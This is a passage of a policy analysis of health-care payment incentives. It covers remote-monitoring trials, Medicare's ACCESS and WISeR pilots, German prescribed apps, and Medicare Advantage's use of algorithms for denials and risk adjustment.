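Bills can't show whether patients benefited. In a 2023 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Mitchell Tang and colleagues compared Medicare patients with high blood pressure at 192 practices that used remote monitoring heavily with similar patients at 942 practices that used it little. Patients at the heavy-use practices filled 3.3% more prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. They also had about 9% fewer emergency visits and hospital stays related to high blood pressure, but that difference could be due to chance. Spending related to the condition rose by $274 per patient. The study used claims, which don't include blood pressure readings, and practices that take up monitoring may differ from others in ways that matching can't correct for.

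Tang and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that primary care practices increased their Medicare revenue by about 20% after adopting remote monitoring, compared with similar practices that didn't. Part of the increase came from additional visits and other care. More visits could mean that staff were finding problems earlier or finding more to bill for, and the revenue figures are consistent with both.

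Randomized trials give clearer evidence, and their results depend heavily on the illness. Some of the best evidence for monitoring is in high blood pressure. Karen Margolis and colleagues assigned 450 patients in Minnesota to usual care or to home monitoring with a pharmacist who adjusted their drugs. After six months, the monitored group's upper reading had fallen 10.7 points more than the usual-care group's, and the difference was still 6.6 points six months after the year-long program ended.

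But home blood pressure readings may help just as much without a connected device. Richard McManus and colleagues ran a British trial of 1,182 patients that compared usual care with treatment adjusted using home readings. After a year, systolic blood pressure was 4.7 mmHg lower than in usual care among patients who sent their readings electronically and 3.5 mmHg lower among those who wrote them on paper. The difference between those two groups could have been chance. Medicare's device fee pays for electronic transmission, which the paper group did without.

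Trials of remote monitoring for heart failure have had mixed results. Sarwat Chaudhry and colleagues studied 1,653 American patients, some of whom reported their symptoms and weight daily to an automated phone line. Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored group had died or gone back to the hospital, compared with 51.5% of the others. In a German trial of 1,571 patients, led by Friedrich Koehler, the monitored group had about 8 deaths per 100 patients a year, compared with 11 in usual care. But doctors and nurses in the German trial watched the data around the clock and could act on it immediately, and the researchers excluded people with major depression, so a practice with one nurse and a dashboard shouldn't expect the same result.

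Monitoring has been disappointing in some other conditions. In Scotland, Hilary Pinnock and colleagues gave daily monitoring to half of 256 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, but it did not delay their next hospital admission. Laura Young and colleagues tested blood-sugar checks in 450 Americans with type 2 diabetes who didn't use insulin. After a year, those who checked had no better blood sugar than those who didn't, even when the meter sent back automatic advice.

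A plausible explanation is that readings help when someone can tell from them what to change and has the time and authority to change it. A high blood pressure reading leads fairly directly to a higher dose, while a bad day with COPD is harder to interpret. Medicare's activity codes pay the same monthly fees for both conditions, so a practice has no financial reason to choose the conditions where monitoring works.

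### Limits on coverage and on vendors

An insurer can respond by covering fewer conditions. Wicklund reported in *Infographic* (2025) that UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, planned to cut back its remote monitoring coverage to only heart failure and high blood pressure during pregnancy. The insurer judged that there was insufficient evidence for other uses, including ordinary high blood pressure.

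The choice is a strange one given the trials, since ordinary high blood pressure has some of the most consistent results. It makes more sense financially, because heart failure and dangerous blood pressure in pregnancy can put someone in the hospital within weeks, while treating ordinary high blood pressure mostly prevents strokes years later, when the member may have another insurer. We can't tell whether the financial incentive influenced UnitedHealthcare, which could also argue that lower blood pressure isn't yet proof of fewer strokes in its own members.

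Medicare has concentrated on who does the monitoring. In July 2026, CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) proposed limiting payment to monitoring by the practice's own employees, starting in January 2027. CMS also proposed requiring a separate visit at the start of monitoring and lowering the value of the device, which it thought now cost less than it had originally estimated. It considered replacing the existing codes with four bundled ones because it didn't believe the existing ones could fully address the Inspector General's concerns.

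Practices have good reasons to use vendors. The typical practice in the Inspector General's data had 70 monitored patients, and 20 minutes for each comes to about 23 hours a month, too little work to justify hiring a nurse. At the full 2026 rates, those patients could bring in $6,944 a month, while the nurse's time would cost about $1,170 at $50 an hour. The difference also has to cover devices and software, but it is large enough for an outside company to offer the whole service in return for a share.

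CMS has put off the ban on contractors until January 1, 2029, after an outcry from the virtual care industry. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the industry's lobbyists said they wanted to use the time to work with CMS on reducing the potential for fraud while keeping the payments. A law firm had already warned, in *OIG’s Call for Increased Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring Misses the Mark* (2024), that some of the recommendations in the Inspector General's first report could reduce patients' access.

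The ban would probably stop some of the worst vendors, and it might also end monitoring at small practices that can't staff it themselves. It wouldn't change what triggers the payment. A practice with its own nurse would still earn the same fees for the same days and minutes, and it would keep the share that used to go to the vendor. HHS OIG's *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed* lists four of its five recommendations as unimplemented, including that CMS find out what health data it is paying practices to monitor.

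### How ACCESS pays for results

ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year voluntary program in traditional Medicare, changes what triggers payment. A participating company gets a fixed sum for managing a patient's condition for 12 months and can use any lawful mix of clinicians, devices and software. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* raises the same concern as PHTI about paying for software by activity, and adds that low running costs make it easier for a company to accept payment that depends on results.

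The program began with four groups of conditions, which CMS calls tracks. The yearly amounts below come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027.

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years | What must improve or stay under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Blood pressure and weight; cholesterol and blood sugar for those with a problem |
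| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 | The same, with stricter cholesterol targets for artery disease |
| Musculoskeletal | People with pain for over three months | $180 | None | Daily function, without a large rise in pain |
| Behavioral health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | Scores on symptom questionnaires |

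These are maximum amounts, of which Medicare pays 80% and the patient 20%. A company may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. For comparison, a practice that billed the activity codes for 16 days and 20 minutes every month in 2026 would receive $1,190 that year, more than three times the $360 for a new patient with high blood pressure.

A patient succeeds on blood pressure if the upper reading ends below 130 or falls by at least 15 points. The final target is harder than the 10-point fall CMS gave as an example in its request for applications. A patient succeeds on weight by losing 5%, or by having a body mass index below 30 without gaining more than 5%. A patient counts as a success only after meeting every target that applies to them, so a company gets no credit for a patient who meets three out of four.

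Medicare pays half of its share in monthly installments and holds back the rest. A company receives the full amount if at least 50% of its patients succeed. Below that, the proportion it receives is its success rate divided by 50%, but never less than half.

Suppose a company has 1,000 new patients with high blood pressure. Medicare's share of the $360,000 payment is 80%, or $288,000, and it pays $144,000 of this during the year.

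- If 500 patients succeed, the company gets the other $144,000. It gets the same if 800 succeed.
- If 400 succeed, its rate is 40% and it earns 40/50, or 80%, of the total. That is $230,400, so Medicare releases another $86,400.
- If 200 succeed, the formula gives 40%, but the floor raises this to half. The company keeps its $144,000 and gets nothing more.

Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional one is worth $576, twice what Medicare pays for a patient in a year. Outside that range, an additional success is worth nothing at the yearly settlement. To encourage companies to do better, CMS also plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and it can remove companies that perform badly. It expects to raise the 50% threshold in later years.

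A second adjustment lets Medicare cut a company's payment by up to a quarter if more than 10% of its patients start a listed service with another provider for the same problem, such as a physical therapy evaluation for the back pain that the company is treating. Medicare applies only the larger of the two cuts. The second adjustment protects taxpayers from paying twice, and patients remain free to see anyone. But it also gives a company with many patients in pain a reason not to suggest a physical therapist, even when one would help.

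### Which patients and which goals pay

The easiest way to reach 50% is to enroll people who were going to succeed anyway. Someone whose upper reading is 134 needs a fall of 5 points, while someone at 160 needs 15. The number of targets matters too. If patients have an 80% chance of meeting each target they haven't already met, a slim man whose only problem is blood pressure has about an 80% chance of success, because he already meets the weight target. A woman who is also obese and has high cholesterol and prediabetes must meet four targets, so her chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%, if the targets are independent. They aren't, because losing weight tends to help with the other three, but she would still be the riskier patient for the same $360. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* reports that providers and companies have raised concerns, including that payments don't adjust for how sick patients are.

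CMS anticipated some of this. Its targets depend on each patient's starting point, which gives companies less reason to avoid people with very high readings. A company can't drop patients who are doing badly, and those who quit or stop answering still count in its success rate. It may ask CMS to approve medical exclusions but can't exclude an entire condition. These rules don't control where a company advertises, however, and an app that mainly reaches confident smartphone users will tend to enroll healthier people even if the company refuses no one.

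Some payment rules make selection easier. In the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, the request for applications allows a company to collect the full first-year rate for a patient referred by another clinician, even if all the patient's measurements are already on target. A company also earns half as much for keeping a patient as for finding a new one, and a patient who switches companies can count as new again.

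Companies also have some choice over when they submit final measurements. In the cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, they can do so up to 90 days before the year ends, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse. CMS keeps collecting readings for monitoring and audit, but these don't affect that payment. A company that reported a good blood pressure reading in month 10 therefore has less reason to find out why the patient's blood pressure rose in month 11.

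ACCESS comes closer to paying for what patients want in some tracks than in others. In the musculoskeletal track, it pays when patients move more easily and pain interferes less with their lives, which is what many of them want. In the cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, it pays for laboratory and device readings. This recreates the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since a company earns money for lowering a patient's blood pressure but not for asking whether the pills make him dizzy. CMS can remove a company for persistent overtreatment, but its claims data are more likely to show a broken hip than the dizziness that led to it. Patients with pain, depression or anxiety do report whether they feel better overall, but the company gets credit for submitting the answer, whatever it is.

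The rates also push companies toward automation, as PHTI expected. A payment of $360 a year is $30 a month, and only half of Medicare's share is certain. At $50 an hour, that would pay for 36 minutes of a nurse's time each month if the company spent nothing on devices, software or finding patients. CMS requires each company to have a physician as medical director and to stay in touch with patients, but it doesn't set how often a person must speak to them. Replacing a phone call with software could lose a practice money under the activity codes, but it saves a company in ACCESS the cost of the call. The company loses revenue only if the patient's results suffer or it has trouble recruiting.

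Patients may disagree about whether that is an improvement, and the payment doesn't directly depend on which they prefer. A 70-year-old who hates phone calls might prefer a text that tells her to change her dose, while someone who lives alone may have found the nurse's monthly call the best part of the program.

The program also favors online companies that never see patients in person. A company in ACCESS can't bill Medicare for any other services to the patients it enrolls, according to CMS's FAQ, so a family practice that enrolled its own patients would give up their ordinary visit fees for $360 a year. The family doctor can instead earn about $30 for reviewing a company's update on a patient, up to roughly $100 a year. These payments should help doctors and companies share information, but they also give doctors a small incentive to send patients to ACCESS.

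### The first months

ACCESS started on July 5, 2026, and has no published results on patients' health yet. The first patients won't finish their 12 months until July 2027. In November CMS was still mailing letters to people on Medicare explaining the program, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from NCPA, an association of community pharmacists.

CMS decided to expand the ACCESS model before any results came in. In spring 2027 it will add four tracks, for heart failure, COPD, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, as Vaidya reported in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (2026). It will also extend the payment period for chronic pain. Officials hope other payers will adopt the same approach, Landi reported. Paying by outcome reduces the financial risk of adding heart failure and COPD, where trials of monitoring have had mixed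 or poor results. If monitoring doesn't help these patients, the companies should lose part of their payment, whereas under the activity codes they would have collected all of it. The payment floor limits that protection, because a company whose patients all missed their targets would still keep half, at least until CMS removed the company from the model.

A companion pilot at the Food and Drug Administration, called TEMPO, lets selected manufacturers supply certain digital devices to ACCESS companies before the agency has authorized them for that use. In return, the manufacturers must collect data on how the devices perform. This could produce evidence much faster than the usual process. But some patients will use unproven devices in a program whose low payment rates reward cheap technology, so the quality of that data is very important.

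The evaluation of ACCESS is unusually good. When someone asks to join, CMS randomly assigns them either to the program or to a comparison group that can't join for a year, at a starting ratio of nine to one. Because everyone in the comparison group also wanted to take part, researchers won't be comparing healthy joiners with everybody else. They should also be able to estimate how much patients would have improved without the program. Medicare never built such a comparison into its activity codes. Five years after it began paying widely for monitoring, and after it had spent $1.5 billion, researchers still had to compare practices that used monitoring with matched practices that didn't.

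### Germany's prescribed apps

Germany pays for health apps on a third basis, activation. A doctor prescribes an app or a sickness fund approves it, and the patient gets a code that unlocks it, usually for 90 days. The fund pays the maker when the patient activates the code. The price is the same whether the patient then uses the app every day or deletes it after an hour, so for that prescription the maker has no financial reason to care which happens.

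The German system instead applies its main test before payment. A federal agency must list an app before the health insurance funds have to cover it, and the maker must show evidence that the app benefits health or improves how care works. An app with promising but incomplete evidence can be listed provisionally while its maker runs a study. The maker largely sets its own price for the first year, within certain limits, then negotiates with the funds' national association.

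The association has complained about the results. By the end of 2024 the funds had spent about €234 million on roughly 860,000 activated apps, and fewer than one in five apps had proved their benefit when first listed. Makers asked for an average of about €541 in the first year, while negotiated prices averaged about €226. The association represents the payers and has an interest in lower prices, but the size of that drop suggests that the funds had been paying high prices for apps whose benefit was uncertain. If prices had been cut early, some makers might never have paid for a trial.

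A 2024 German law moves partway toward ACCESS. From 2026, price agreements must tie at least 20% of an app's price to its performance. Makers must also report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. These figures are easy to collect, but use is a doubtful measure of success. A patient with insomnia who learns to sleep well should soon stop opening the app, so a maker whose price depended on frequent use would earn less when its app worked.

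## When the funder or its contractor keeps the savings

ACCESS pays companies when patients' health improves or stays under control. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a Medicare pilot that began six months earlier, pays companies a share of what Medicare saves when they deny requests for treatment. In each of six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), a technology company uses AI and clinicians to review doctors' requests for 13 kinds of service. Private Medicare Advantage plans have an even more direct interest in spending less, because they receive a fixed payment for each member and keep much of what they don't spend.

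### Unnecessary care and expensive care

Care is unnecessary if it won't help the patient enough to justify its risks, however little it costs. The WISeR list includes arthroscopic surgery to wash out or trim an arthritic knee. In 2002, Bruce Moseley and colleagues reported a trial in which 180 patients got either this surgery or a sham operation, and the real surgery relieved pain no better. An insurer that refuses to pay for it protects patients as well as its budget. The list also includes implanted nerve stimulators, which cost thousands of dollars but aren't waste for the people who regain bladder control with them.

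The amount a payer saves by denying care doesn't show whether the patient needed it. Suppose two women each ask for a $1,000 spinal injection. The first has had three injections without relief, and the second could walk again after her last one. Denying either request saves the payer $1,000, so someone would have to read the women's medical histories to see which denial was a mistake.

Some savings also come from denying appropriate care over paperwork errors. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), WISeR companies may deny requests that contain technical errors. If the second woman's clinic leaves out a page and never resubmits the request, Medicare saves the same $1,000.

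### The payment formula

Doctors in the six states can request approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the company denies an advance request and doesn't later approve it, Medicare's regular claims contractor must reject any claim for that treatment. CMS calculates the company's payment for such a denial in four steps:

1. **Regional benchmark.** CMS works out what Medicare typically pays for a visit that includes the service, using approved claims from the same state over the previous 12 months. It adjusts these to current local rates and leaves out the patient's share.
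2. **Discount.** CMS subtracts the percentage of claims for that service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company shouldn't earn money for savings that Medicare was already making.
3. **Payment rate.** The company gets 25% of what remains.
4. **Quality adjustment.** CMS scores the company on measures such as accuracy and speed. It pays the full amount for a score of at least 85%, 95% of it for a score from 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

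In short:

**payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality adjustment**

For example, if a service has a benchmark of $1,000 and the discount is 8%, $920 remains, and a quarter of that is $230. A company with a middling quality score gets $218.50, and one with the worst score still gets $207. For claims reviewed after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid.

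The formula doesn't subtract the cost of whatever the patient gets instead. If a man who is denied an injection has back surgery a few months later, Medicare may lose money overall, but the company still earns its $230.

Medicare also pays the company nothing for requests that doctors never make. If a clinic stops offering a useless procedure because it expects a denial, Medicare saves money but the company gets no share. The company therefore earns the most when doctors keep submitting requests and it keeps denying them.

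### When a wrong denial pays

Suppose a company could approve a request that meets Medicare's rules or wrongly deny it. Let P be its payment if the denial stands, and u the chance that a resubmission or appeal reverses it. Having a clinician review the denial costs h, and dealing with a reversal costs c. Compared with approval, the company's expected gain from the wrong denial is

(1 − u) × P − h − u × c

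This is positive when

**u < (P − h) / (P + c)**

The table uses invented costs of $40 for the clinician and $60 for a reversal, along with an 8% discount and a full quality score. The last benchmark is close to the average Medicare payment for a stimulator service in 2024.

| Benchmark | Payment if the denial stands | A wrong denial pays if the chance of reversal is below |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $69 | 22% |
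| $1,000 | $230 | 66% |
| $17,200 | $3,956 | 98% |

A modest chance of reversal makes it unprofitable to wrongly deny a cheap service, but a company would gain on average from wrongly denying stimulators even if nine out of ten of those denials were reversed. This doesn't show that any company does the calculation, and most reviewers presumably want to get the answer right. But software tuned only for income would be strictest on the most expensive services, whether or not they were the most wasteful.

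### How far the safeguards reach

CMS argues that the payment method discourages improper denials. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections, including audits that count toward the quality score. CMS can also withhold payment from a company that performs badly or remove it from the program.

Software can approve a request on its own, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. This creates a useful bias toward approval, provided the clinician actually examines the request. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model* argues that clinicians often rely too heavily on AI recommendations, and asks CMS to track how long they spend on each proposed denial and how often they disagree with the software.

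PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the company in Texas, approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. If the physicians step in before any denial, they approve more than half of the requests that didn't pass at first, so they aren't simply confirming the initial result. If they step in only after a denial, more than half of the initial denials are overturned.

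Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, and the company must review it each time at its own expense. It is paid only once per patient and service, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. But CMS treats a request made 120 days or more after the first decision as new for payment purposes, so the company can apparently be paid again for a patient who needs regular injections. The company also seems to keep its payment for the original denial if a clinic resubmits on day 130 and wins approval, even though Medicare now pays for the treatment.

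The company loses its payment if a formal appeal succeeds, even years later. But a provider can appeal only after performing the procedure and having Medicare reject the claim. Few clinics will want to implant a $17,200 device on those terms, and if the patient gives up, there is no appeal.

The quality adjustment is weaker than it sounds. A company with 10,000 standing denials at $230 each earns $2.3 million. Dropping from the top quality band to the middle one would cost it $115,000, which it could recover with about 530 more denials. The threat of removal from the program is probably a stronger deterrent.

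None of these rules makes the company pay for a patient's wait. If the company denies a request in March and approves it in April, it loses the $230 it might have earned, but it loses no money over the patient's month of pain unless its quality score drops.

### What happened in the first year

Much of what is known about WISeR's early months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In October 2026 it obtained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

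- In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The limit was three.
- In Arizona, CMS had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters at all.
- In Washington, Virtix Health had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer missed the deadline for opening its online portal, then missed an extension. CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

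Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems hadn't affected clinical reviews. The released records contain no written replies from the other two.

A rushed start can produce wrong approvals as well as wrong denials. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, EFF). The company earned nothing from those requests, so financial incentives don't explain everything that went wrong.

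Denial rates seem to differ widely between companies, though the public figures are patchy. EFF found that in the first three months Virtix denied more requests than it approved, and two companies together denied over 20,000. In Texas, Cohere approved 84% of requests, which means it denied about 16%. The companies review different mixes of services and doctors, so the gap doesn't prove that Virtix was too strict. But all six companies work under the same payment formula, which suggests that management, software or local practice also matters a great deal.

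The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, referred Think Global Health's question about denial rates to CMS, according to its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. The article also reports an engineer's claim that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no part. If that is true, the companies' incentives would have less influence than critics fear. But the claim is hard to reconcile with CMS's own rules, under which the companies decide.

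The most detailed figures on waiting come from Washington State, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that waits grew from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks. It describes these figures in one place as the time to get approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. The University of Washington's hospitals separately reported waiting 15 to 20 days for decisions, even urgent ones, and had almost 100 patients waiting for spinal injections.

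Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman, was one of the Washington patients who had to wait. Virtix denied his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, he couldn't leave the house or drive, and he canceled an anniversary cruise. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but his provider refused while it was contesting the denial. After the injection he could walk again. Under the rules, Virtix should have earned nothing from his case, so it counts as a success for the safeguards.

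These accounts come from opponents of the program. Cantwell is a Democrat who wants to end it, and hospitals lose income when Medicare denies their claims. The survey also had no comparison group. Still, the CMS letters independently confirm that delays were common.

### What the records don't show

Delays and denials don't necessarily harm patients' health. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, and they don't follow individual patients. In comments that EFF obtained, Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain. These accounts matter, but people with complaints are more likely to fill in a feedback form.

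Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 through June 2026. Spinal steroid injections were 15% less common than expected, and the other services in the study were down by nearly 20%, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Hannah Neprash, who led the research, said the study couldn't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

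The drop could mean that WISeR is working as intended, that doctors are giving up on useful treatments because of the paperwork, or that there was a backlog that later cleared. Counting denials or dollars won't show which explanation is right. Doctors with no stake in the result could find out by reviewing a random sample of denied requests, including those nobody resubmitted, and then following the patients' pain and mobility for a year.

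### Medicare's defense

CMS points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the program leaves Medicare coverage unchanged, excludes emergencies, and targets services with a history of fraud or overuse. Clinicians who make ten or more requests and have at least 90% approved can earn an exemption from review.

The strongest part of this defense is that doctors aren't neutral either. A pain clinic paid by fee-for-service has a reason to recommend unnecessary injections, and a reviewer paid to deny them may partly offset that. But two opposite incentives don't reliably produce the right answer for each patient, especially when the reviewer, unlike the doctor, knows the patient only from a file.

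CMS could have paid the WISeR companies for reviews without giving them a share of the savings. It pays its regular claims contractors according to what their reviews cost them. Its recovery auditors do keep a portion of the overpayments they find, but they work only after Medicare has paid, so their mistakes cost clinics money but don't stop treatment the way a WISeR company's mistakes can.

*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, looks at what the program could save. Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide on the listed services in 2024, 83% of it on skin substitutes, which are products for treating stubborn wounds. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200, while spending on everything else on the list was nearly flat.

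Most of the growth therefore came from prices, which a reviewer can't change. Medicare addressed prices separately in January 2026 by setting a national rate of about $127 per square centimeter, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects this rate to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%, without any review of whether individual patients need them.

Of the 1.1 million people who received a service on WISeR's list in 2024, 86% had treatment for orthopedic pain and only 9% had skin substitutes. About 207,500 of them lived in the six WISeR states. KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, but CMS could add services. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained mentions MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances. A wrong denial or a three-week delay could do much more damage for those services.

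### Congress and the pilot

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) found that the notice effectively transferred decisions about claims to the companies, and that their technology and pay could affect the outcome. GAO was judging what might happen and called the program's actual effects unclear.

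Ron Wyden, one of the senators who had requested that decision, then proposed a resolution to repeal the program. The Senate defeated it along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Some Republicans have opposed the program too. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have blocked money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that replaced it kept the program running. That law expires on December 11, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so the program's future is uncertain.

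### An algorithm for nursing-home stays

Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers, cover more than half of the people on Medicare. Under capitation, a plan that refuses to cover a $1,000 service keeps the $1,000 at first. However, federal law requires plans to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement.

The best-known dispute over AI in these plans concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compares a patient leaving the hospital with a database of earlier patients and predicts how long she will need in a nursing home or other rehabilitation. The prediction could help a family prepare, but it becomes a problem if the insurer treats it as a limit. Even if the tool predicted the median stay perfectly, half of patients would need longer.

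Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported in 2023 on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom alone. A judge ruled in her favor more than a year later. Ross and Herman also reported that naviHealth told its staff to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay.

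UnitedHealth says that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions and that its medical directors apply Medicare's rules. If staff had a target that discouraged them from using their judgment, having a human in the process would have offered limited protection.

In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company automated more of its reviews over the same period, but the pandemic also changed who needed nursing homes, so the timing alone can't show that software caused the rise.

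Families of UnitedHealth members sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023, and members of Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, filed a similar suit a month later. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could consider, without reinterpreting Medicare's rules, whether the company had kept that promise. He also excused the families from finishing the government's appeals process first. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had denied anyone necessary care.

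### What an overturned denial proves

The families' lawyers alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the other denials were wrong.

Medicare Advantage plans denied about 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to a separate KFF analysis. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of those denials and won about 81% of the appeals, so about 9% of all denials were reversed. The true share of wrong denials could be close to that or far higher, because nobody appealed the other 88.5%.

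The health department's Inspector General reported in 2018 that people had appealed only 1% of plans' denials between 2014 and 2016, but that plans overturned 75% of the denials that were appealed. In 2022 the office used the better method of having experts review a random sample of denials from 15 large insurers. About 13% of the denied requests for prior authorization met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for them. That is much lower than the 90% in the lawsuit, but 13% of 4.1 million annual denials would be more than 500,000.

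The number of appeals affects an insurer's finances more than how many succeed. If patients appeal a tenth of wrong denials and win every time, the insurer still keeps the money from the other nine-tenths. Making appeals easy could therefore protect patients more than penalizing insurers when they lose. WISeR is better in this respect, because clinics can resubmit a request without limit and the company bears the cost.

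### The same plans are paid to find disease

A Medicare Advantage plan can gain by recording more diagnoses as well as by saving money on care. Medicare pays plans more for members who are expected to need more care, a practice called risk adjustment. It multiplies a base payment by a risk score that depends on the member's age, recorded diagnoses and other factors. If the base is $1,000 a month and a diabetes diagnosis adds 0.2 to a member's score, recording that diagnosis brings the plan an extra $200 a month, or $2,400 a year.

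Risk adjustment reduces plans' incentive to avoid sick people, but it also gives them a reason to make members look as sick as possible on paper. Insurers send nurses to members' homes to check for conditions. They also use software to search old records for diagnoses that doctors didn't report. Hospitals use similar coding software for their own bills.

Finding a disease can help the patient if treatment follows. If a home visit reveals an irregular heartbeat, for example, a blood thinner may prevent a stroke. The Inspector General estimated in 2024 that plans received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments and related chart reviews, with no other record of care for those conditions that year. Either many of the diagnoses were wrong, or many people with real diseases weren't getting care for them.

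Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that people in private Medicare plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. They compared whole markets as private enrollment grew, so the result doesn't depend on which patients choose private plans. Part of the gap may reflect doctors in traditional Medicare recording too few diagnoses, since their fees mostly don't depend on them.

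In January 2026 Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had overcharged Medicare in this way. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for possible diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them to their notes, sometimes months after the visit.

An insurer can therefore use one AI to search a man's records for signs of heart failure, which would raise the plan's income, and another to estimate how soon he can leave a nursing home, since an earlier discharge would lower its costs. If the insurer tuned both only for profit, they would portray him as very ill when Medicare calculated its payment to the plan, but ready to go home when the plan was paying for his nursing home stay. This could happen without either tool stating anything false, if the insurer searched harder for the evidence that favored it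 in each case.

### When members leave before prevention pays

An insurer that keeps its savings has a reason to invest in prevention, but many members leave before the investment pays off. Hanming Fang and colleagues reported in 2022 that about a fifth of members left their American commercial health plans each year, although some later returned. Turnover is slower in Medicare Advantage, where David Meyers and colleagues found in 2023 that nearly half of members had left their insurer's contract within five years.

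Suppose an AI coach costs $600 per person and prevents $100 of medical spending in each of the next ten years. A funder that covers the person for all ten years would save $1,000 in medical spending, ignoring interest and deaths. An insurer that loses a fifth of its members every year can expect to save only $357, because 80% of them remain after one year, 64% after two, and so on. A Medicare Advantage plan that loses half its members in five years can expect to save about $505. Neither would recover its $600, so neither would buy the coach on financial grounds, even though it saves money overall.

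If every insurer bought the coach, each would also gain from healthier people switching from its rivals. But an insurer that didn't buy it would get the same healthier customers without paying. Employers, public programs or a rule requiring all insurers to cover the service could solve this. American law already requires most private plans to cover certain preventive services at no charge to patients.

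Turnover therefore favors software that pays off quickly, such as a tool that prevents hospital readmissions within 30 days. Risk adjustment further weakens the case for prevention that takes longer to save money. If a plan prevents a woman's diabetes, it avoids the cost of treating it but also loses the $2,400 a year that Medicare would have paid for the diagnosis. When that payment matches the average cost of care, the plan gains nothing from prevention, and the saving goes to Medicare. Medicare partly offsets this with bonuses for plans with high quality ratings, which depend on measures such as cancer screening and blood pressure control.

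## Hospitals as buyers: billing, bed use and safety penalties

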